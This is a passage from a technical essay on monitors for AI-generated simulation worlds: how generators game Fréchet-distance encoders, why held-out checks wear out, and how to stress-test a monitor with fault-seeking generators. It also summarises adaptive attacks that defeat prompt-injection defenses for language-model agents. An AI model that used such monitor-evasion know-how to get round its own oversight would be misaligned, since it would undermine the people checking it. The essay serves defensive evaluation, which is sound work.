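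A third monitor may add almost nothing. For example, a correlation of 0.5 would arise if no encoder could detect the fault in 5.3% of faulty houses and each monitor independently missed 5% of the rest. A third monitor would then lower the joint miss rate only from 5.5% to 5.3%, and adding more would barely lower it further. No encoder that works from the recording can detect a fault that never shows in it.

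Nobody appears to have measured these correlations for monitors of generated worlds. The closest evidence is from 2026, when researchers tuned image generators to lower the Fréchet distance under some encoders and then scored them with others.

### Training on the Fréchet distance

Researchers had long used the Fréchet distance to evaluate generators but seldom to train them, because a reliable estimate takes about 50,000 pictures and a training step handles far fewer. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, got around this with a method called FD-loss. It keeps a running average of the generated pictures' embeddings and updates it with each batch of 1,024:

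$$\mu_t=\beta\,\mu_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}},\qquad\beta=0.999$$

A second running average supplies the covariance. The encoder stays frozen, and gradients pass through it to the generator from the current batch only.

Tuning pMF-H, a generator that makes a picture in one step, with InceptionV3 as the encoder reduced its pictures' distance from the ImageNet training photographs from 2.29 to 0.72. ImageNet's validation photographs score 1.68, so by this measure the generated pictures resembled the training photographs more closely than other real photographs did. Yet when people compared real photographs with pictures from a version of pMF-H that scored 0.77, they still preferred the real ones, a difference the metric no longer measured.

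Distances under different encoders have different scales, so Yang and colleagues divided each one by the distance of the validation photographs under the same encoder. A ratio of 1 means the generated pictures are as close to the training photographs as the validation photographs are. The table shows the ratios for pMF-B, a smaller generator, after training on different encoders, none of which was CLIP.

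| Trained on | Ratio under that encoder, before and after | Ratio under CLIP | Ratio under InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | – | 23.30 | 1.98 |
| InceptionV3 | 1.98 → 0.48 | 21.07 | 0.48 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1.93 → 0.34 | 19.66 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2 | 10.13 → 2.11 | 15.83 | 2.91 |
| MAE | 13.81 → 1.11 | 13.19 | 3.83 |
| SigLIP 2 | 31.03 → 3.61 | 10.84 | 4.60 |
| SigLIP 2 and InceptionV3 | – | 13.75 | 0.53 |
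| SigLIP 2, InceptionV3 and MAE | – | 9.81 | 0.56 |

Training on InceptionV3 cut the ratio measured with InceptionV3 by 76%, but cut the ratio measured with CLIP by only 10%. A developer who had held out CLIP would have known that most of the gain was specific to InceptionV3.

The last column shows that a held-out encoder can also raise a false alarm. Training on SigLIP 2 more than doubled the ratio under InceptionV3, even though Yang and colleagues found that generators trained on the newer encoders produced pictures with better object structure than the generator trained on InceptionV3. An old encoder may penalize real improvements that it represents poorly, so a developer cannot treat every disagreement between encoders as evidence of gaming.

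### Fréchet hacking

Yang and colleagues also gamed InceptionV3 on purpose, by raising the learning rate a hundredfold and training pMF-B on two scores computed with it. The Fréchet distance improved from 3.31 to 2.09, but the average ratio over six encoders worsened from 13.70 to 50.66, and the pictures had obvious artifacts and unnatural colors.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, observed a milder version under ordinary training and called it Fréchet hacking. They tuned JiT-B, another image generator, on InceptionV3 alone. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the distance under InceptionV3 fell by 29.4% while the distance under CLIP rose by 8.5%. They also searched for a single noise pattern that would lower the InceptionV3 distance when added to pMF-B's pictures. The one they found lowered it from 3.31 to 2.56, even though the noise was plainly visible.

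Their remedy, AdvFD, adds an encoder that changes during training. The generator first updates its weights to lower the distance under the frozen encoders and the changing one. The changing encoder then updates its weights to raise the distance between real and generated pictures, which makes it sensitive to whatever still separates them. A flaw that the encoder misses now may therefore increase the distance later.

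The changing encoder has an easy way to cheat. If it multiplies all its outputs by $c$, the Fréchet distance grows by $c^2$ without revealing any new difference. Gao and colleagues prevent this by rescaling its output $\psi(x)$ with the mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$ of the real pictures' embeddings:

$$\bar\psi(x)=(\psi(x)-\mu_r)\,(\Sigma_r+\epsilon I)^{-1/2}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. After rescaling, the real embeddings have a mean of zero and roughly equal spread in every direction, so multiplying the outputs by a constant gives no advantage. Without this step, JiT-B's distance under InceptionV3 ended at 10.69 instead of 0.79.

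Gao and colleagues trained JiT-B on SigLIP 2, InceptionV3 and MAE and held out ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2 and CLIP. AdvFD lowered the average held-out ratio from 8.45 with FD-loss to 6.03. When they froze AdvFD's additional encoder, the ratio was 8.71, which suggests that the encoder has to adapt to be useful. But that encoder was a copy of InceptionV3, already one of the training encoders, so a different frozen encoder might still help. Training longer with FD-loss also worsened the held-out ratio, to 8.63. It worsened the distance under InceptionV3 too, from 1.00 to 1.71, so overfitting to the training encoders cannot be the whole explanation.

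### The gap between training and held-out scores

Two other papers report results on the same split of encoders. *Amortized Moment Matching for Visual Generation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents AMFD, which trains networks to estimate the means and covariances. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents MGFlow, which sorts the embeddings into as many as 16 clusters, each with its own mean and covariance, and matches generated clusters to real ones. This constrains much more of the distribution than one mean and one covariance do.

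The table gives average ratios for the largest version of each generator. The training column is calculated from the published averages for all six encoders and for the three held-out ones.

| Method | pMF-H, training encoders | pMF-H, held-out | JiT-H, training encoders | JiT-H, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 7.65 | 6.09 | 6.25 | 9.07 |
| FD-loss | 1.09 | 2.69 | 0.86 | 4.44 |
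| AMFD, without class labels | 1.20 | 2.30 | 0.80 | 2.78 |
| AdvFD | 0.98 | 2.50 | 0.67 | 2.93 |
| MGFlow, best version | 1.02 | 1.88 | 0.71 | 2.57 |

The pMF-H columns are easier to interpret than the JiT-H ones, because the original JiT-H takes 50 steps to make a picture and its tuned versions take one. FD-loss lowered pMF-H's ratio by 86% under the training encoders and 56% under the held-out ones. MGFlow lowered it by 87% and 69%. AdvFD improved on FD-loss's held-out ratio by 34% for JiT-H but by only 7% for pMF-H.

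Every method improved the scores from both the training encoders and the held-out encoders, but improved the training encoders' scores more. Under the training encoders, the tuned JiT-H pictures were closer to the training photographs than real validation photographs were. Under the held-out encoders, they were about 2.6 to 4.4 times as far away as the real photographs.

An average can hide large differences between held-out encoders. With FD-loss, JiT-H had a ratio of 0.86 under ConvNeXt-v2, 2.10 under DINOv2 and 10.37 under CLIP. A developer who held out only ConvNeXt-v2 might have concluded that the pictures were as good as photographs.

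### When both scores improve

If the training score improves while the held-out score gets worse, the second encoder has detected a change that the first did not penalize. This is the clearest use of a held-out encoder, although the change could still be harmless. Improvement on both scores is harder to interpret, because the pictures may really be better or may have developed flaws that both encoders miss.

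There is good evidence that FD-loss brings real improvement. Yang and colleagues collected 2,929 votes from 17 people, who preferred pictures from generators tuned on three encoders to those from the original generators, in all three families tested. But the voters were comparing grids of nine pictures for visual quality, so they could have overlooked faults that matter to a robot, such as a cupboard without a handle. Yang and colleagues believe that some flaws escaped all six encoders.

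Counting errors may be one thing that several encoders all miss. GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their prompts, uses an object detector instead of comparing embeddings. In a comparison that Zhang and colleagues compiled, training the text-to-image generator FLUX.2 with FD-loss on three encoders raised its overall GenEval score from 0.794 to 0.802, but lowered its counting score from 0.791 to 0.716. The generator also went from four steps to one, but that does not seem to explain the drop, since a one-step version trained by another method scored 0.806 on counting. Chance may account for part of the drop, because the whole test contains only 2,212 pictures in six categories. Still, the drop is what one would expect if none of the three encoders represents counts well.

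AMFD's results on the same generator suggest that more encoders do not necessarily help. Training on ten encoders rather than three gave an overall GenEval score of 0.845 instead of 0.846, and a slightly lower counting score. The earlier pMF-B results show that the choice of encoder matters more than the number. Adding InceptionV3 to SigLIP 2 worsened the held-out CLIP ratio, but adding MAE as well made it better than with SigLIP 2 alone.

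The Fréchet distance's insensitivity to rare defects also affects all six encoders. Replacing the encoder would not solve this, but checking individual houses might.

### Why encoders share blind spots

Encoders may miss the same things because their training images, training objectives or architectures are similar. CLIP and SigLIP 2, for example, both learn from web captions, so both may miss what captions leave out.

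The ratios for pMF-B give some idea of how much encoders have in common. Training on SigLIP 2 reduced the held-out CLIP ratio by 53%, more than training on any other single encoder. Both are transformers that learn from captions. But MAE, a transformer that learns without captions by filling in hidden parts of images, reduced the ratio by 43%. The two convolutional networks, InceptionV3 and ConvNeXt-v2, reduced it by only 10% and 16%. Architecture may therefore matter as much as captions here, though the encoders also differ in age, size and training data. These figures measure how much training on one encoder improves the ratio under CLIP. They don't show whether the two encoders miss the same flaws, but encoders that reward the same changes are probably less independent as checks.

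The image pairs that CLIP confuses provide more direct evidence. On the 15 pairs that differ in orientation or direction, CLIP got 2 right and the improved SigLIP got 4, so both failed on at least 9. Over all 135 pairs, both failed on at least 53. The pairs were chosen because CLIP confuses them, so these shares would be lower for ordinary pictures. But a developer worried about doors that open the wrong way would gain little by using one of these encoders to check the other.

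Attacks show how training against several encoders can make a held-out one a weaker check. In experiments by Zhang, Jha and colleagues, an encoder with a different architecture would have been an excellent check on changes computed against only one architecture, but not on changes computed against both architectures. The encoders that the latter changes fooled build on CLIP, so a less closely related one might have resisted better. This implies that tuning a world generator against a varied group of encoders removes the faults that any of them detects, and the remaining faults may be especially likely to pass the next encoder too.

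### Using disagreement as a warning

A developer can also use other scores during training to identify rewards that look too high. *GARDO* compares a picture's rank under the training reward with its average rank under two other scores. If the training reward ranks the picture much higher, the method penalizes the generator for diverging from a saved copy of itself on that picture. It periodically replaces this copy with a more recent one. Only about 10% of pictures get the penalty.

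The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 after 600 steps of training to write the words requested in a prompt.

| Score | Original | Ordinary reinforcement learning | *GARDO* | Role in *GARDO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text rendering | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.92 | Training reward |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.07 | 4.67 | 5.07 | Helps decide the penalty |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.92 | Helps decide the penalty |
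| PickScore | 22.40 | 21.82 | 22.41 | Not used |
| ClipScore | 28.2 | 27.9 | 28.7 | Not used |
| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 8.11 | 9.75 | Not used |

Ordinary training improved the text but lowered all five other scores, so any one of them would have served as a warning. *GARDO* kept nearly all the improvement in text without those losses.

*GARDO* describes all five scores as unseen, but the researchers used two of them to help decide which pictures to penalize. When they trained the same generator on GenEval instead, those two scores rose, while HPSv3, which played no part in the penalty, fell from 9.70 to 9.27. The drop was much smaller than under ordinary training, where HPSv3 ended at 6.73, but a developer who checked only the first two scores would have missed it. PickScore, ClipScore and Aesthetic Score are also all based on CLIP, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three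 independent scores would be.

For generated houses, a developer could similarly ask people to review the houses that one monitor rates as typical and another rates as strange. But if the developer uses those people's judgments to decide which houses to keep, the second monitor is no longer held out.

### How a held-out encoder gets used up

An encoder is no longer held out once developers use its score to choose between versions of a generator, even if the score is never part of the training objective.

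In their image experiments, Gao and colleagues tested four weights for the changing encoder. The weight behind their main JiT-B result had both the best held-out score and the best distance under InceptionV3, so the held-out score may not have decided the choice. Either way, choosing among four options uses only two bits of information.

Zhang and colleagues chose a setting that stabilizes MGFlow by doing 26 short training runs, each with one encoder. For each encoder, they adopted the value with the lowest average over six encoders, including the three they later reported as held out. They chose among eight values for each of two encoders and ten for the third, which gives 640 possible combinations, so the selection could use up to 9.3 bits of information from the held-out encoders. In the worst case, that would raise the chance of a misleading pass from 0.1% to 64%. The actual effect was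 probably small, since the best value improved the average by at most 12% over the worst, while MGFlow improved pMF-H's held-out ratio by 30% over FD-loss.

Zhang and colleagues' text-to-image experiment compromised its tests more directly, by using them to select the reference pictures. MGFlow's best version scored 0.900 on GenEval, compared with 0.794 for the original generator. But 53,357 of the reference pictures came from GenEval's own prompts, and Zhang and colleagues kept only those that passed GenEval's correctness test. They chose the rest with PickScore, their other test. The generator may well have improved, but neither test was an independent check.

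A whole research field can make a held-out encoder less useful as an independent check in the same way. Between April and September 2026, these methods reduced JiT-H's held-out ratio from 4.44 to 2.57 on the same three encoders, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2 and CLIP. Researchers are more likely to develop and publish methods that do well on such a benchmark, so these encoders will gradually become targets even if nobody trains on them.

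### Rotation and reserves

One response is to rotate encoders, so that the generator trains against a different one in each round. A trick that fools only the first encoder stops working when the second replaces it. But a fault that all of them miss is never penalized, and once the generator has trained against every encoder in the rotation, none of them is held out. AdvFD resembles a very fast rotation, because its additional encoder changes after every two generator updates, and it still left a gap between training and held-out scores.

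A developer could instead reserve an encoder for a few important decisions, such as whether to release a generator. This encoder should return only a pass or a fail, because a list of flagged houses would show the developer what to change. Even then, repeated use weakens the check. If the encoder rejects 90% of faulty generators and its verdicts are independent, a developer who submits seven faulty versions has a 52% chance of getting at least one through.

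Once a reserve has guided several decisions, the developer can move it into training and replace it with a new one. Suitable replacements may be scarce, because a new encoder trained on the same captions and given the same frames may miss what the old one missed. A reserve that uses different information could fail more independently. For a house generator, it might compare the robot's recorded actions with its movements to detect that the robot kept moving forward where the floor plan has a wall.

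## How to test a monitor with an optimized generator

Before relying on a monitor, its owner would normally check it on a random sample. Suppose people inspect 300 houses from the generator and find none that is faulty and got past the monitor. If a share $p$ of all the generator's houses were like that, the chance of finding none would be

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

This is 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so the owner can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of houses are faulty and pass.

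That is weak evidence of how well the monitor detects faults. If 2% of houses are faulty, the sample contains only about six faulty ones, and a monitor that misses 39% of faulty houses has a 5% chance of catching all six. To show that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of faulty houses, the owner would need about 300 of them, which would take a random sample of about 15,000 houses.

The bound also holds only for houses drawn the same way as the sample, and an optimizer draws them differently. Suppose one house in a thousand has a fault that the monitor misses. A random sample of 300 houses has a 74% chance of including no faulty ones. But if faulty houses get the monitor's best scores, a developer who keeps the top-scoring house of every 1,000 will choose a faulty one 63% of the time.

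The CLIP-based detector that Inkawhich and colleagues attacked accepted every optimized image but fewer than 10% of natural images of unfamiliar things. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found a similar gap when they tested simulated humanoids trained to stay standing. With random starting positions, it took a median of 110,000 episodes to find one fall. The researchers then trained a network on earlier, clumsier versions of each humanoid to predict which positions would cause falls. When they used this network to choose positions, the median dropped to 33 episodes.

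### Adapting the test to the monitor

Research on defenses against adversarial perturbations has long had this problem. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that other researchers quickly find that most proposed defenses don't work as reported, largely because the original tests were poor. The paper calls for adaptive evaluation, in which the tester knows how the defense works and designs the test around it.

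Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) still found this problem when they retested 12 defenses meant to stop people from manipulating language models, in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The original papers for most of these defenses reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two of the defenses, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

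A test may find no weakness because the test itself is weak. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) propose a way to check for this. They modify a defended classifier so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial version within the permitted limit, then run the original test on the modified classifier. Of 13 published tests, 11 failed to find enough of these adversarial versions. Other researchers had already broken nine of the defenses evaluated with those 11 tests, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that the other two were also broken.

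The owner of a world monitor could similarly make a copy that passes any house with a green lamp in the kitchen. If a generator tuned against this copy never learns to add the lamp, its failure to get past the real monitor is only weak evidence that the monitor is robust. The owner should also test the copy on as many random houses as the generator tried, because if the lamp appears in them just as often, the weakness is too easy to find to be a useful check.

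### Setting up the test

The owner first needs faults in known locations. Existing sets of planted anomalies, such as *WorldAuditBench*, consist of finished worlds, so a generator cannot adapt them. The owner can instead plant faults in the generator's library of parts, such as walls without collision shapes. The generator can then use or avoid these walls, and the simulator's records show which houses contain them.

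Three copies of the same generator train with this library, using the same method and the same number of houses:

| Generator | What earns a reward | Does it receive the monitor's verdicts? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Learnability | No |
| Pass-seeking | Learnability, if the house passes the monitor | Yes |
| Fault-seeking | A consequential fault in a house that passes the monitor | Yes |

If the control's faulty houses pass more often after training than before, the cause is incidental drift, because the monitor had no influence on that generator. The fault-seeking generator's miss rate minus the control's measures directed evasion, which is how much more often the monitor misses faults when a generator is trained to produce faults that pass. The pass-seeking generator tests the intermediate case, where developers optimize the monitor's score without wanting any faults.

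The owner also has to state what the tuned generators can learn about the monitor. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: final verdicts only, verdicts with scores, and full access to the model's inner workings. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, describes an attacker that knows a defense's inputs, prompts and decision rules but not its weights, and gets at most 10 rounds of queries.

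Researchers disagree about such caps. Nasr and colleagues argue that a tester should have ample computing power, since the aim is to learn whether a defense works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. But a developer's training run has a limited length, so the owner of a world monitor needs to know both. A practical test therefore uses several compute budgets, including one well beyond the planned training run.

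A planted fault should count only if it changes what agents do. Otherwise the generator could put the faulty wall behind a wardrobe, where no robot would ever touch it. Carlini and colleagues describe the same requirement for malware detectors, where a disguised program counts as a success only if it still does its damage. To check this for each faulty house, the owner can repair the fault in a copy and run the same robots in both houses. The robots should include some that bump into walls.

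The comparison needs enough runs that chance differences rarely count as faults. Suppose the owner counts a fault if it raises the success rate by at least 10 percentage points. If robots succeed half the time in both houses and make 100 runs in each, chance will produce a difference that large for about 9% of harmless faults. A generator rewarded for such differences would accumulate these false positives. With 400 runs in each house, the false positive rate falls to about 0.3%, and repeating the runs for houses that qualify would reduce it further.

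Finally, a judge whose verdicts are never shared with any of the generators should inspect a sample of the apparent misses. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure none exploited the scoring system. In a generated world, a generator might make a wall without a collision shape look like a bead curtain. The simulator's records would still list a fault, but a person would see that a robot should be able to walk through the curtain.

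### What to measure

The main result is the miss rate at each budget $B$:

$$m(B)=\frac{\text{faulty houses that pass the monitor}}{\text{all faulty houses}}$$

counting only faults that change agents' behavior. A single budget can mislead. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, which tests language-model agents, attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time on the first try, but between 8.3% and 19.0% of the time within 15 rounds. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the length of the search to see whether it finds more. If it does, the owner has not yet found the monitor's worst miss rate.

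The number of houses generated is a better unit for the optimization budget than KL divergence. In experiments with reward models, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for a similar amount of optimization, so they advise against using it to compare methods.

The owner should set every monitor to the same false-alarm rate, since a monitor that flags every house would never miss a fault. How common faulty houses become also matters. Suppose tuning for learnability raises the control's faulty share from 2% to 12% and its miss rate from 30% to 45%. The share of its houses that are faulty and pass the monitor then rises ninefold, from 0.6% to 5.4%, while the miss rate rises only 1.5-fold.

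For a strong monitor, another useful measure is the number of houses a tuned generator makes before one with a confirmed fault passes. The owner should repeat the search several times and report the median and range, because a single search may find a miss early by luck. The measure adds little for a monitor that already misses 30% of faulty houses, because the first miss takes only three or four attempts.

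Different generators may also find different weaknesses. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, pooling the results of three attacking models revealed up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best model found alone. An owner who can run several fault-seeking generators should therefore count a kind of fault as missed if any of them gets it past the monitor.

To measure transfer, the owner tests the houses tuned against one monitor on a second monitor that had no part in the tuning. The results show how correlated the two monitors' misses are. Most of Inkawhich and colleagues' optimized images also passed a detector built on a CLIP model they had not optimized against, and 83% did when the familiar classes came from ImageNet rather than pet breeds.

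These figures don't estimate how often the monitor fails on ordinary houses. Uesato and colleagues estimate this rate by weighting each test result by how common that case normally is, divided by how common it is in the test. Suppose 1% of ordinary houses have glass walls, but half of 1,000 test houses do. Each miss in a glass house then counts as $0.01/0.5=0.02$, and each miss in another house as $0.99/0.5=1.98$. With 100 misses among the glass houses and one among the others, the estimate is about 0.4%, while the raw figure is 10.1%. This method works only if the owner knows how the test houses were chosen, and the owner of a heavily tuned generator rarely does.

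### Reading a set of results

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) states in its test plan what either outcome would mean. Owners of monitors should do the same, because supporters of all four views could find support in a table like this one. The numbers are invented miss rates, each based on 400 faulty houses. The video monitor uses an encoder that represents motion.

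| Generator | Checked by | Before tuning | 1,000 houses | 10,000 houses | 100,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | CLIP monitor | 30% | 31% | 34% | 45% |
| Pass-seeking, against CLIP | CLIP monitor | 30% | 35% | 52% | 73% |
| Fault-seeking, against CLIP | CLIP monitor | 30% | 42% | 71% | 94% |
| Fault-seeking, against CLIP | Video monitor | 20% | 22% | 27% | 36% |
| Fault-seeking, against CLIP | Explorers that act in the house | 25% | 25% | 27% | 26% |
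| Fault-seeking, against video | Video monitor | 20% | 24% | 35% | 52% |

The rise from 30% to 94% fits the view that any measure under pressure will be gamed, but it comes from a generator rewarded for hiding faults, which few developers would build. The pass-seeking row is better evidence. That generator was not rewarded for faults, yet the monitor ended up missing 73% of them, 28 points more than in the control.

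**A monitor kept out of training stays informative.** In the control row, the miss rate's rise to 34% after 10,000 houses could easily be chance, but its rise to 45% after 100,000 is more than four times the standard error of that rise. Keeping the monitor out of training helped a great deal but didn't preserve its original accuracy, so the owner would have to measure the miss rate again during long training runs.

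**Stronger encoders can make monitors harder to evade.** After 100,000 houses, the video monitor missed 52% of the faults tuned against it. The CLIP monitor would have reached that miss rate after roughly 2,200 houses, so evading the stronger encoder as often took about 45 times as much optimization. But the video monitor's miss rate was still rising when the test ended. Testing with more houses would show whether it levels off or only takes longer to reach 94%.

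**Worlds must be tested by acting in them.** The explorers' miss rate barely changed, while the video monitor's rose from 20% to 36% on the same houses. Nothing was tuned against either of them, so comparing the two is fair, but comparing the explorers with the 94% is not. The result suggests that the explorers share fewer of CLIP's blind spots than the video monitor does. To learn whether the explorers withstand optimization pressure, the owner would have to tune a generator against them.

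In the last row, the video monitor missed faults in 208 houses (52%). Supporters of stronger encoders and of interactive testing would also want to know which faults these were. A better encoder could help with most of these houses if only 20 have faults that never appear in the recordings, but with far fewer if 150 do.

### Planted faults and published tests

Planted faults may be easier or harder to hide than natural ones. A missing collision shape is easy to plant and confirm, while a learned simulator's errors can be subtle and leave no record to check against. Tests of AI agents that try to break image defenses show that constructed cases can mislead. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), one agent broke 75% of defenses rewritten as teaching exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. A later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that the language models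 Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 scored 75% and 79% on the exercises, but 13% and 30% on the real defenses. Two monitors that do equally well on planted faults could differ just as much on natural ones. Owners can reduce this risk by adding to the test faults that reviewers have found in the generator's ordinary output.

Publishing a test also gives developers a target to train for. Within about two months of *WorldAuditBench*'s release, Yang and colleagues had trained their auditor for the same task. They kept the benchmark's environments out of their training data, which makes the result fair. But as more developers build auditors for the same families of anomaly, a high score will become weaker evidence that an auditor can detect other kinds of fault.

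Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep a small amount of information secret, as long as it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. Tests of monitors could follow a similar rule, with the owner publishing the procedure but drawing new faults for each test. After repairing the monitor, the owner should also tune new generators against it, since the old houses would show only whether the repair stopped known tricks. This repeated work is getting easier. In *Claudini* (2026), an AI research agent designed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.
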